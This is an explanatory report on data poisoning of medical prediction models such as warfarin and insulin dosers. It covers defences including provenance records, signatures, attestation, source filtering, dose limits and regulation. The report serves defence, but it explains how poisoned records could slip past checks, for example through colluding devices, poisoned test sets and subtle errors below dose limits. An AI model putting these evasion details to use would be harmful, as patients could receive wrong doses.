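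Training many models, each on different patients, and having them vote gives a guarantee that is easier to understand, because each false contributor can change only one vote. Suppose 50 models vote 40 to 10 on whether a new patient's glucose will fall dangerously low. It would take 15 false contributors to produce a tie, so 14 or fewer cannot change the prediction. For an unusual patient, the models are likely to disagree even without an attack. If the vote is 27 to 23, the guarantee covers only one false contributor.

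## Whether provenance records can establish that data are genuine

Statistical checks are based on what a record contains, so a false reading that resembles a genuine one can pass them all. Provenance records document where data came from and what happened to them on the way. If these records are good, a developer can use them to establish which device sent a reading and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether the right person was wearing the sensor or whether that person was honest. The records are probably most useful after someone discovers an attack, when the developer has to work out which data to remove and which models to retrain.

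### What a provenance record contains

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a general format for provenance called PROV. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) builds it from three kinds of thing. An entity is something with a history, such as a reading or a dataset. An activity creates, uses or changes entities. An agent is the person, organisation or program responsible.

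Dexcom's server smoothed the glucose reading of 142 mg/dL to 139. PROV represents the two values as separate entities, the smoothing as an activity and the server's software as an agent. Another entry records that 139 derives from 142. Such entries can link a reading to a dataset, and the dataset to a model.

Anyone can write a provenance record in the PROV format, including someone who intends to deceive. The documentation for prov, a software library for the format, explains that PROV captures someone's account of what happened, not an absolute truth. Two people's conflicting accounts of the same reading can both be valid PROV.

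HL7, which develops standards for exchanging health data, has adapted PROV for medical records in its FHIR standard. HL7's *Resource Provenance* allows an entry to include the time, the place, the source records and a digital signature. The published version, Release 5, requires an entry to identify only the data it describes and at least one agent, which can be a patient or a device. Earlier versions also required the time of recording.

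The application that creates the data also writes the provenance entry, so malware in a glucose app could fabricate both a reading and a matching history. The system that receives the data often writes a separate FHIR audit record, and comparing that record with the provenance entry could expose some fabrications.

### Signatures, attestation and logs

Cryptography can make parts of a provenance record hard to forge. Suppose a glucose sensor sends its serial number, a running count, the time and the value 142. It signs this message digitally with a private key stored in the sensor, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If an attacker on the Bluetooth link changes 142 to 192, the check fails. The time and the running count let the receiver detect old readings that are sent again, and gaps in the count reveal deleted readings.

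A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this message. It would defeat the Bluetooth attack that Elnawawy and colleagues simulated.

Remote attestation checks the software that handles the reading. IETF's *RFC 9334*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, describes three roles. For a glucose app, they could work like this:

1. The phone (the attester) computes a fingerprint of the software it is running and signs it with a key built into its hardware.
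2. A verifier compares the fingerprint with those of approved software.
3. The company's archive (the relying party) uses the verifier's answer to decide whether to accept the phone's readings.

Remote attestation proves that a phone was running approved software when it produced the evidence. It stops someone from sending invented readings through a modified app, but not from exploiting a flaw in the approved one.

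Tamper-evident logs protect readings after they arrive. The log uses a hash function $H$, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that changes completely if the data change at all. Each entry's fingerprint $h_i$ depends on the new record $r_i$ and on the fingerprint before it:

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1}\,\Vert\,r_i).$$

The symbol $\Vert$ means joining the two pieces of data. If an intruder changes one old record, every later fingerprint stops matching. The intruder could recalculate them all, so the company has to give outsiders its latest fingerprint regularly. A blockchain does this by having many computers keep copies of the log. Sending the latest fingerprint to an independent auditor every night could do much the same job more simply.

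A log proves that a record has not changed since an outsider received its fingerprint, but not that the record was true when it arrived.

A permanent log of health data also creates a privacy problem, because a patient may later want the data deleted. A company can keep the readings elsewhere and log only their fingerprints. But a glucose reading has only a few hundred possible values, so an outsider could compute the fingerprint of each one and look for a match. To prevent this, the company has to combine each reading with a secret random number before computing its fingerprint.

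In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, Stokes and England (2021) apply cryptographic checks to the training data, the software that trains the model, the finished model and the test set. The test set needs checking because an attacker who can change it could hide the damage from the developer.

Unlike any of these methods, verified enrolment prevents one person from opening a hundred accounts, provided that staff check each participant's identity and medical records and allow only one account per person.

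### One reading, link by link

The table follows the 142 mg/dL reading through a chain that uses all of these methods. The chain is a design based on published standards and does not describe any company's service.

| Link | What it establishes | Attack it stops | Attack that still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinic enrols the patient | A real patient opened one account | Invented patients, duplicate accounts | Paying real patients to lie |
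| The sensor signs 142 | The message is unchanged since signing | Altering readings over Bluetooth | Deceiving the sensor, stealing its key |
| The phone attests to its software | The phone was running the approved app | A modified app | A flaw in the approved app |
| The server smooths 142 to 139 and signs the result | The server produced 139 | Swapping values on the way to a researcher | Taking over the server |
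| The log stores both values | Neither has changed since it was logged | Editing the archive later | Supplying false data from the start |
| A donation service removes identifiers and signs the dataset | The dataset is the one the service released | Distributing an altered copy | An error or dishonesty inside the service |

Signatures are hard to keep intact when a server smooths the readings. Suppose the server averages three readings of 135, 142 and 140 to get 139. The sensor signed the original readings, so its signatures do not match 139. To check the smoothed value, a researcher needs all three signed readings and the formula.

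Routine storage can invalidate a record's signature. HL7's *Digital Signatures*, in a draft of the next FHIR release, explains that a server normally assigns its own identifier to a new record and updates the time of the last change. If the signature covers those fields, it no longer matches. The sender can leave them out of the signature, but then anyone can alter them unnoticed. The record can instead be signed after the server stores it, but it is unprotected until then.

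According to HL7, systems that exchange records directly generally rely on a secure connection instead of signing the records. The connection protects a reading as it travels between two servers, but a researcher who receives it years later has no signature to check. If a record is signed, the standard covers how to confirm that the signature is mathematically valid and that the content is unchanged. It leaves other questions to local policy, such as whether the signer was entitled to sign that kind of record.

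Removing identifiers breaks the link between a reading and the sensor that produced it. Tidepool deletes device serial numbers before it shares donated data, and a sensor's signature would also identify the device. A donation service could check every signature before removing it and then sign a statement that all the readings had passed, but researchers would have to trust the service instead of checking the sensors' signatures themselves. If each donor keeps the same one-way code throughout, researchers can still tell which readings came from the same donor, which they need to know to filter data by source.

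Filling gaps by interpolation, as MetaboNet-Bench does, adds values that no sensor measured. A complete provenance record would mark these values as calculated and list the two readings each was calculated from.

Developers of other crowdsourced sensor systems rarely keep records this detailed. *Secure and Trusted Crowdsensing for Outdoor Air Quality Monitoring* (Marche, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) found that almost all the systems it reviewed used standard formats that can store details such as the sensor type, time and location with each measurement. Most systems also filtered or calibrated the measurements, but their developers did not fully describe how.

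### Valid signatures on false data

Data can be false even when every step in the provenance chain works correctly. If a participant lends their watch to a friend, the watch still produces valid signatures for the friend's readings. An approved app can also sign a record of a meal the participant never ate.

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, describe a regulator that puts sensors around factories and trains a model to identify which emissions make a city's air worse. A factory that emits a harmful chemical releases it next to the sensors on days when the city's air is likely to be good. The sensors measure the chemical accurately, but the model fails to learn that it is harmful.

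The sensors in this example sign their data using physical unclonable functions, which derive a key from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. The team also assumes that a blockchain stores the provenance records. The attack works even though these protections establish which sensor took each measurement.

Without such protection, an attacker might steal a key and sign readings that no sensor took. If the manufacturer gave every sensor its own key, the attacker can imitate only one sensor, but if all sensors of one model share a key, the attacker can imitate any number of them.

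Old devices are another weak point because a manufacturer may be unable to add a protected key to a device it has already sold. Attestation also depends on continued support. According to the 2026 drafts listed in IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, the verifier needs trusted information about the device and its approved software. If the manufacturer stops supplying this information, a genuine phone running a newer version of the app could fail the check.

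If a developer accepts unsigned readings from old devices, attackers can easily bypass the signatures by pretending to have an old device. Refusing those readings would exclude patients who can't afford a new device. Glucose sensors should be easier to upgrade than watches or home heart monitors, because patients replace them every week or two.

Provenance checks do not prevent collusion by real patients who use their own sensors. Twelve such patients, enough to make up 2% of the Johns Hopkins dataset, could be paid to take part and still pass every identity check and send only validly signed readings.

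### Filtering by source

A developer can still use reliable source labels to look for contributors whose data make the model worse. In 2017, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, proposed the following method:

1. Group the records by source, for example by device, account or software version.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted records and another without those from one source.
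3. Test both models on trusted data, meaning records that the developer has verified.
4. If the model trained without the source does better, discard that source's records. Then move on to the next source.

A hundred false records from the same device are easier to detect when tested together than when tested one at a time, as in Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). Grouping records by source also saves time, because the developer trains a new model for each source instead of each record.

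The team tested the method on simulated devices. Compromised devices sent only false records and honest devices sent only genuine ones, which makes the groups easier to tell apart than if attackers mixed false and genuine records. The models sorted artificial data into two classes. The table shows their average accuracy when each device sent 50 records.

| Compromised devices | No filter | RONI | Source filter | Genuine data only |
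|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 40% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 73.8% | 92.7% |
| 60% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 72.8% | 92.4% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 91.4% |

The filter helped a lot when many devices were compromised. When only 10% were compromised, it did worse than no filter, probably because it excluded uncompromised devices. This is discouraging for medicine, where an attacker is more likely to control 2% of contributors than 40%. The results also depended on how many records each device sent. With 100 records per device, the filter no longer helped once half of the devices were compromised.

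In a test with 1,000 training records, the filter improved on using no filter only if it had at least 120 trusted records. It needed about 280 for the resulting model to perform nearly as well as one trained only on genuine data. A glucose-monitoring company could collect trusted data in a supervised clinical study, but if it could do that for enough patients, it would need crowdsourced data less.

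In their later paper, Baracaldo and colleagues added a calibration step that measures how much the model's accuracy changes when the developer removes an honest source. They rejected a source if removing it improved accuracy by more than one standard deviation above the average for honest sources. If these changes follow a bell curve, about 16% of honest sources will exceed that limit. In a study of 592 patients, the filter would wrongly reject about 94. A higher limit would keep most of them but also accept more attackers.

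The team also designed a version for developers who have no trusted data. It splits each source's records between training and testing, and leaves out a source's own test records when evaluating that source. Otherwise an attacker could supply false test records that agree with the false training records. This version stopped helping once 25% of the data were false.

Two colluding devices can also get past the filter. In one simulation, a model sorted cases by a single number, and the correct cut-off was 0. False records from devices A and B moved the cut-off to 4.54. Removing A's records moved it back towards 0, so the model's results then conflicted with B's false test records. Measured accuracy fell from 89% to 78%, which made A's records appear genuine. The filter could still catch B, and the team's solution is to retest the other devices whenever it catches one. In the worst case, this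 raises the number of tests from the number of sources to its square, or from 592 to about 350,000 in a study of 592 patients.

If 12 patients collude, each account may contribute too little data to affect the model measurably. Grouping accounts by clinic or by the week they joined might put several of the colluding accounts in the same group, if the developer correctly guesses what they have in common.

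The filter also depends on accurate source labels. If an attacker could attach other patients' codes to false readings, the filter might reject those patients' genuine data. Signatures prevent this, so signing and filtering work better together. But a backdoor hardly changes accuracy on ordinary patients, so the filter would probably miss it. The filter might also reject data from a patient with a rare condition if nobody in the trusted data has it.

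### Medical models built on untraceable data

Many medical researchers do not ask even basic questions about where their data came from. Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, examined a stroke dataset and a diabetes dataset on Kaggle, a website where users share data. The team found 125 studies that had used them to build models that predict disease. There was evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice, and a medical device patent cited one model.

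The team checked each dataset against nine items from TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for reporting medical prediction models. The items include when, where and how the data were collected. The datasets met none of the nine, according to the Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2026), where Gibson works.

The datasets had visible warning signs. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026), they contained thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values, which is unusual for real patient data. Researchers who used the stroke dataset also disagreed about its source, variously crediting clinics in Bangladesh, clinical volunteers, or health records from the consulting firm McKinsey.

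One author defended a stroke study's dataset by citing 25 other articles that had used it. The journal later retracted the study. According to Hassan, Ahmad and colleagues' *Retraction Note* (2026), the authors could not provide further information about the data's origin or accuracy, and all of them disagreed with the retraction.

The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reports that developers had built 11 more of the models into computer or phone tools. Two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still online.

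Nobody has shown that an attacker created these datasets, and they may simply be synthetic data. Kaggle told Retraction Watch that it allows synthetic data, that such datasets are not meant as primary evidence for medical research, and that it relies on its community to report where data come from. But the case shows that an attacker might be able to upload an invented dataset and wait for researchers to use it, without breaking into a device or recruiting a patient. A digital signature would not have helped much, because it would have proved only who uploaded the file.

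This route is available mainly for models trained on public data. A manufacturer that trains on its own archive should at least know which accounts its readings came from.

Such an attack would spread more easily because researchers often reuse the same few datasets. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of 169 studies, found that 60 had used the same public dataset of 400 cases or a direct copy of it. The review does not suggest that the dataset is false, but an error in it would affect all 60 studies. Copies can also lose information about their origin. *Copycats* (2024) found duplicated medical image datasets on sharing platforms with missing licences and patient details.

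### Removing a bad source afterwards

Without a way to trace data, a misleading dataset can stay online even after a researcher objects to it. Another Kaggle dataset was presented as photographs of stroke patients, but it included celebrities and people with Bell's palsy, a different cause of facial drooping. Adrian Barnett, one of Gibson's co-authors, told Kaggle that the dataset was scientific nonsense, but Kaggle removed it only after a dental journal complained that it contained the journal's copyrighted images, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026).

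The dataset's page now shows an error message with no explanation. Kaggle did not answer a question about how it informs people who have used a dataset it removes. The stroke dataset that Gibson and colleagues criticised is still online. In July 2026, a new paper justified using it on the grounds that more than 100 articles already had, a figure taken from Gibson and colleagues' criticism of the dataset.

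With good provenance records, a developer could respond to a false source in four steps:

1. Find every record from that source.
2. Follow the derivation entries forward to every dataset and model that used those records.
3. Remove the records, retrain the affected models and test them again.
4. Tell everyone who received the data or the models.

The second step has to include personalised models. If a company adapted a poisoned base model to 10,000 patients, correcting the base model does not correct the 10,000 adapted versions, so the company has to adapt the new base model to each patient again.

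A log also helps after someone steals a key. Suppose a thief takes a sensor's key on 1 March and the company finds out on 1 June. The thief can put any date on a false reading, so the company can't rely on the dates in the signed messages. But the log records when each reading arrived, so the company can discard all readings that arrived after 1 March, including some genuine ones.

Developers often notice a wrong prediction before they know which source caused it. Poisoning traceback works backwards from a model's errors to the training data or contributors responsible. *UTrace* (2024) applies this method to models that several parties train together while keeping their data private. Once traceback identifies a few suspicious records, provenance can connect them to a device or account, and so to other false records that traceback missed.

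Identifying the source of data is harder when a donation service has removed the identifiers. The service could keep a protected table that links each donor's code to an account and device. If a manufacturer reported a compromised group of sensors, the service could tell researchers which codes' records to delete without revealing whose they were. The service would still depend on researchers to delete their copies.

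If the developer has found all the false records, retraining from scratch on the corrected archive removes their influence completely. Continuing to train the old model on clean data may only weaken that influence. Retraining takes little computation for a warfarin equation but a lot for a model trained on five million people's wearable data. A developer who has trained 50 separate models on different patients and combines their predictions by vote would need to retrain only the model that used the false contributor's data.

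None of this reverses treatment that patients have already received. If the company also recorded which version of the model produced each recommendation, it could at least identify the patients who received advice from the poisoned version and ask their doctors to review their doses.

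## Whether a poisoned model would be stopped before harming patients

Even if false records pass every data check, the developer may still reject the model trained on them. After release, a fixed dose limit, a doctor or the patient's own glucose alarm may keep a wrong dose from causing harm. These safeguards would probably stop a model that makes large errors in most patients, but they are much weaker against small errors that last for months and errors that affect only a few people.

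### What an average can hide

Before releasing a model, a developer tests it on patients whose data it has not learned from. Suppose an attack causes a dose error of 50% in 1% of the test patients, while the other 99% have the model's ordinary error of 10%. The average error is

$$0.01\times 50\%+0.99\times 10\%=10.4\%.$$

Without a clean version of the model, the developer cannot tell that the figure should have been 10%. Chance can also move the average by about this much. If patients' errors typically differ from the average by 8 percentage points, the average for a test of 500 patients will vary by about $8/\sqrt{500}\approx 0.36$ points, depending on which patients are in it.

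Testing a model on each patient group separately makes targeted harm easier to detect. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends reporting results separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, clinical site and type of equipment. But unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about a group, the test need not include enough people from that group to give a statistically reliable result.

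Some groups of patients are too rare for testing to reliably catch harm to them. About 0.25% of the patients in Liu and colleagues' warfarin data had two copies of the CYP2C9\*3 gene variant. A test of 500 similar patients would include one or two of them on average, and would have a 29% chance of including none.

A developer could also look at the largest individual errors. In the example above, five of the 500 patients would have errors of 50%. But unpoisoned warfarin models also make large errors, especially in patients who need low doses, so five bad predictions might not look suspicious.

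### When the test data are poisoned too

Many developers hold out a random part of the data they collect as a test set. If 2% of the contributors are fake, about 2% of the people in the test set will be fake too, and their records will agree with the error the attacker wants.

In the earlier example of a rare genotype, adding one false 60 mg record for every two genuine records raised the predicted warfarin dose from the correct 15 mg a week to 30 mg. The table shows how a correct model and the poisoned one would score on a test set with the same mix of false and genuine records.

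| Model | Prediction | Mean squared error, genuine patients only | Mean squared error, mixed test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 15 mg | 0 | 675 |
| Poisoned | 30 mg | 225 | 450 |

The poisoned model looks better on the mixed test set, so a developer choosing between the two would pick the one that doubles these patients' doses. The correct model would have the lower average absolute error here, though (15 mg against 20 mg), because most of the group's records are still genuine.

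The FDA's draft says that test data should generally come from different clinical sites than the development data, and that developers should not have access to the test data while building the model. It warns that misleading patterns are particularly hard to identify when both datasets contain them. The FDA had accidental patterns in mind, such as a ruler that appears only in photographs of melanomas, but the advice also protects against poisoning.

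People who send data from home have no clinical site. The closest equivalent is to recruit the test patients separately, verify their identities, and measure the outcome with a test the patients do not control, such as laboratory blood work. An attacker would then have to get into a second, better-guarded study.

### Limiting what a learned model can do

A safeguard that limits each dose can work even if nobody knows the model is poisoned. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) describes an insulin delivery system designed on the assumption that the learned model may be malicious. The system pairs that model with a simple controller, which calculates a dose from the current glucose reading and the insulin still active in the body. The controller is a standard feedback formula and does not learn from other patients' data, so poisoning cannot affect it.

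Each time a new glucose reading arrives, the system does the following:

1. The learned model and the simple controller each propose an insulin rate for the next 30 minutes.
2. The software adds up how far the learned model has departed from the simple controller over the past three hours.
3. If the total is within a limit, the pump follows the learned model. If not, the software adjusts the dose to fit the limit.

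The limit rests on the idea that all correct dosing methods deliver about the same amount of insulin in the long run and differ mainly in timing. A learned model can help by anticipating a meal and starting the insulin early, so GlucOS lets it deliver up to three hours' worth of background insulin (the insulin a person needs even without eating) in advance. For someone who needs 1 unit an hour, that is 3 units. If the expected meal never comes, the glucose that the body steadily releases should use up the extra insulin over the next three hours.

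Venugopalan and colleagues tested the limit on 21 simulated patients. The attack made the learned model order ten times the dose it would otherwise have ordered. The table shows the average share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The American Diabetes Association recommends at least 70% of the time.

| Dosing method | Time in range |
|---|---|
| Learned model, no limit | 88.44% |
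| Learned model with limit | 86.84% |
| Simple controller alone | 82.48% |
| Tenfold overdose, no limit | 0% |
| Tenfold overdose with limit | 78.22% |

Without the limit, the attack kept the simulated patients' blood glucose below 70 mg/dL the entire time, which would probably have killed real people. With the limit, the attacked system did only about 4 points worse than the simple controller alone. When there was no attack, the limit lowered the learned model's performance by less than 2 points.

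These results are impressive, but time in range does not distinguish low glucose from high. The patients under attack spent about 22% of their time outside the range, and the paper does not report how much of that was below it. Low glucose is the more immediate danger, and the team's own goal was to limit time below the range to less than 4%.

GlucOS also relies on accurate readings from the patient's glucose sensor. This would be a serious weakness against an evasion attack, because both the model and the controller would act on false readings. It matters less for poisoning, because the patients harmed usually have sensors that haven't been tampered with.

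One person has used the full system to control a real pump. In a week without any attack, the pump followed the simple controller's commands 27.1% of the time and the learned model's 39.9% of the time. The two agreed the rest of the time. Since the limit takes effect so often in ordinary use, a manufacturer could not treat its activation as a sign of poisoning.

A further check compares each fall in glucose with the fall the system predicts from the insulin it has delivered. If glucose drops at least 30 mg/dL an hour faster than predicted, the system stops the insulin. This protects people whose bodies suddenly become more sensitive to insulin, as happens during exercise. The check probably would not detect a poisoned model, because the system records the overdose and so predicts a rapid fall in glucose.

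### Predicting harm and correcting the dose

GlucOS limits how far a model can stray, whether or not harm is likely. *KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) instead tries to predict harm, using a neural network to forecast the patient's glucose and active insulin. If the forecast enters a dangerous range, the software plans a return to safe levels and replaces the controller's commands with its own.

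In simulations, KnowSafe prevented harm in 92.8% of cases, compared with 50.9% for fixed rules and 52.7% for a method based only on data. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) described an earlier monitor that prevented harm in 54% of cases. These percentages do not show whether KnowSafe is better than GlucOS, because the teams simulated different attacks and measured success differently.

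KnowSafe is less suited to guarding against poisoning. It is designed on the assumption that a fault occurs once and lasts for a limited time, whereas a poisoned model makes the same mistake whenever the same situation arises. KnowSafe's forecasting network also has to be trained on data from simulated or real patients. If that data came from the same contributors as the dosing model's, an attacker could corrupt both. The simple controller in GlucOS does not have this problem.

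Both systems would be useful even if nobody attacked an insulin pump, because limits on the dose also protect patients from software faults. Zhou and colleagues count 92 FDA recalls of automated insulin delivery systems over a decade.

### Errors too small to trigger a limit

Venugopalan and colleagues tested extreme attacks but not subtle ones. If a poisoned model gave 0.2 units of insulin an hour too much to a patient who needs 1 unit an hour, it would deliver 0.6 extra units over three hours, far below the limit of 3. As the patient's glucose fell, the simple controller would calculate a lower dose, widening the gap between its dose and the model's, so the error could not grow forever. But the patient might still have low glucose more often than with a clean model.

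KnowSafe has a similar gap. If a model keeps a patient's blood glucose at 170 mg/dL when it should aim for 130, the glucose never enters the dangerous range, so the software doesn't intervene.

Developers can also build limits into the model itself. Abtahi recommends these constrained models and cites Dynasmile as an example, orthodontic software that reduces a video of a smile to 13 points on the face and 8 measurements. If poisoning made it place a point where no human face could have one, a simple check would reveal the error. Other models combine a neural network with explicit medical rules. One of these predicted diabetes with up to 80.52% accuracy, which Abtahi describes as comparable to that of unconstrained models.

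Constraints that block impossible predictions can still allow wrong ones. Suppose a constraint prevents a warfarin model from predicting a higher dose for a patient with the rare genotype than for an otherwise identical patient without it. If the other patient needed 30 mg, the constraint would block a prediction of 40 mg. But it would allow the 30 mg prediction that the false records produced, even though the patient with the rare genotype needs 15 mg.

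Insulin dosing is also an unusually favourable case for stopping a poisoned model, because a sensor shows the effect of a dose within hours. Feedback on other treatment decisions is slower or absent.

| Model's output | What could reveal an error | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin dose | Glucose readings | Minutes to hours |
| Warfarin dose | INR blood test | Days |
| No warning of high blood pressure | A cuff measurement, if someone takes one | Months or years |
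| Priority for a donor organ | Differences in survival between groups | Years |

A missed warning may be the hardest error to notice. People can discover that a warning is false by measuring their blood pressure, but without a warning they have no particular reason to check.

### Doctors and patients as a safeguard

Whether a doctor catches a wrong dose depends partly on how wrong it looks. A doctor would probably question 72 mg of warfarin a week but might well accept 37 mg for someone who needs 21 mg, especially if the doctor is using the model because the right dose is hard to guess.

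A doctor is also unlikely to see a pattern in the errors. If 0.25% of warfarin patients have the rare genotype, a doctor with 200 warfarin patients will probably have one of them or none. The manufacturer learns of the problem only if doctors report the wrong doses they reject. Suppose an attack affects 100 patients and doctors reject 80 of the wrong doses. Twenty patients still get the wrong dose, and if each doctor treats the error as an isolated mistake, the model stays in use.

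For software that advises doctors, the FDA's draft recommends testing the doctor and the software together. In medical imaging, this usually means a reader study, in which doctors interpret images with and without the software. Such a study shows whether the software helps overall. To find out how often doctors would overrule a poisoned model, researchers would have to include deliberate errors in the software's advice, some large and some small enough to look reasonable. Testing only obvious errors would overestimate how often doctors would overrule a model poisoned to give plausible but wrong advice.

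The FDA also notes that people may be less likely to notice a change in performance when a process is highly automated. In automated insulin delivery, for example, software that updates the dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and no doctor reviews them one by one.

In GlucOS, the patient is the last safeguard. The system fits a straight line to the past 20 minutes of glucose readings, extends it 15 minutes ahead, and warns the patient if glucose is about to fall too low. Six students with type 1 diabetes, who already had ordinary glucose alarms, used these warnings for two months, and their average time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.7% to 1.6%. The study had no comparison group or simulated attack. Still, a patient who gets a warning can eat sugar without knowing why the insulin dose was too high.

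### Comparing several models

After release, a manufacturer can monitor whether a model is becoming less accurate. This is a poor test for a model that was poisoned before release, because its early results already include the errors caused by the attack. If it has always made the same mistakes in one group of patients, its performance looks stable.

Abtahi proposes a method called MEDLEY (Medical Ensemble Diagnostic system with Leveraged Diversity), which runs a model alongside several others on the same patient and shows doctors where they disagree. The others should come from different companies, use different designs, or be older versions of the same model. Poisoning only one of the models would make it disagree with the rest.

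According to Abtahi, even expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases. MEDLEY would therefore measure the usual rate of disagreement at each hospital and look for unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise for one group of patients.

Suppose a hospital runs two models on 10,000 patients a month, and they normally disagree on 400 of them (4%). An attack then changes one model's answers for 50 patients in a group of 100.

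| Patients | Usual disagreements | Disagreements after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 400 | 448 |
| The targeted 100 | 4 | 52 |

The monthly total typically varies by about 20 by chance, so a total of 448 might draw some attention but would not be conclusive. The rise from 4 to 52 would be obvious if someone looked at that group separately.

MEDLEY is still only a proposal for detecting poisoning. Abtahi labels all of its suggested uses unvalidated and has not assessed how much computing power it would need or whether it would work in a clinic. It is also unclear how many alerts doctors would get, and they may start to ignore the alerts if most turn out to be harmless.

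A more basic weakness is that different models may have learned from the same false data. Two companies could train on the same public dataset or adapt the same base model. In Abtahi's own scenario of fake patients, the false visits enter the health records that train every later model in the health system, so all of those models could agree on the same wrong answer.

One of Abtahi's rules for interpreting disagreement could make this worse. If models with different designs agree with each other but differ from older versions, the rule treats the change as probably legitimate, for example because medical practice has changed. Poisoned data shared by the newer models would produce the same pattern. A hospital therefore needs to know what data each model was trained on before it treats their agreement as evidence. A simple formula that isn't trained on patient data, like the controller in GlucOS,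 would be a more independent comparison.

### What US regulators ask for

Abtahi argues that regulators focus on gradual changes in performance and do not require adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. The FDA in the United States now pays more attention to attacks than this suggests, although much of what it asks for is only a recommendation.

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, updated in February 2026, recommends that manufacturers protect the integrity of a device's data and show that their protections work. The recommended tests include vulnerability and penetration testing, in which testers look for security flaws and try to break in, according to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026). The FDA also recommends that manufacturers describe how they would defend against an attack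 that could harm many patients at once. Its example is bedside monitors that all restart together, but a single attack that poisons a model could also harm many patients.

The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning among the threats to these devices, according to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* that the FDA is asking dramatically more security questions about AI devices, including questions about poisoning. Some of the questions are about devices that never connect to the internet.

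Both FDA documents are non-binding, so Abtahi is right that they do not require adversarial testing. But a manufacturer that cannot answer a reviewer's questions about poisoning may still have trouble getting its device authorised.

Penetration testing would also miss some of the attacks described earlier, because patients who are paid to lie about their symptoms while wearing genuine sensors do not break into anything. To test for this, a developer could add records from simulated false contributors to a copy of the training data, retrain the model, and see whether the usual checks detect the damage.

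The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans that let a manufacturer make agreed changes to a released model without a new application each time. If a plan allows retraining on users' data, the tests it specifies become the main barrier to a poisoned update. Those tests should therefore use trusted data from patients not included in the retraining, and report results for small patient groups.

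Monitoring after release is less certain. In its 2025 draft guidance, the FDA says manufacturers should generally have a monitoring plan. But it generally doesn't require the plan in applications under the 510(k) route, which clears devices because they are similar to an existing product. Manufacturers must still report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but a small dosing error that never causes an obvious incident could go unreported.

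### What European regulators ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, legally requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data. It does not prescribe a particular test, so Abtahi's claim is correct in a narrow sense, but a manufacturer covered by the article cannot ignore poisoning.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's summary, a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety laws, including medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms the date in the final text.

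The duties could also become narrower for medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the amendment, lets the Commission limit AI Act requirements where product law already gives equal protection. CADE Project's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* lists medical devices among the products this could affect. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) would also change the medical device rules and the AI Act's list of product laws.

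Until 2028, manufacturers have to rely mainly on the existing medical device rules. Biasin and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that these rules leave much of the detail on cybersecurity to non-binding guidance, while the proposed AI Act mentioned cybersecurity explicitly.

The European Health Data Space, an EU system for sharing health data across borders, could make the question more pressing. Abtahi describes it as connecting the data of about 450 million people in 27 countries through federated learning, and warns that three to five compromised countries (11% to 19% of participants) could poison shared models. Corrupting several national authorities would be very difficult, so a dishonest hospital or data supplier within one country seems a more realistic threat.

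The same system could help detect an attack, because a model that works well in 26 countries and badly in one would stand out. The Commission has until March 2027 to adopt the detailed rules. Abtahi recommends that they require adversarial testing, security certification for vendors, and aggregation rules that can withstand dishonest contributors.
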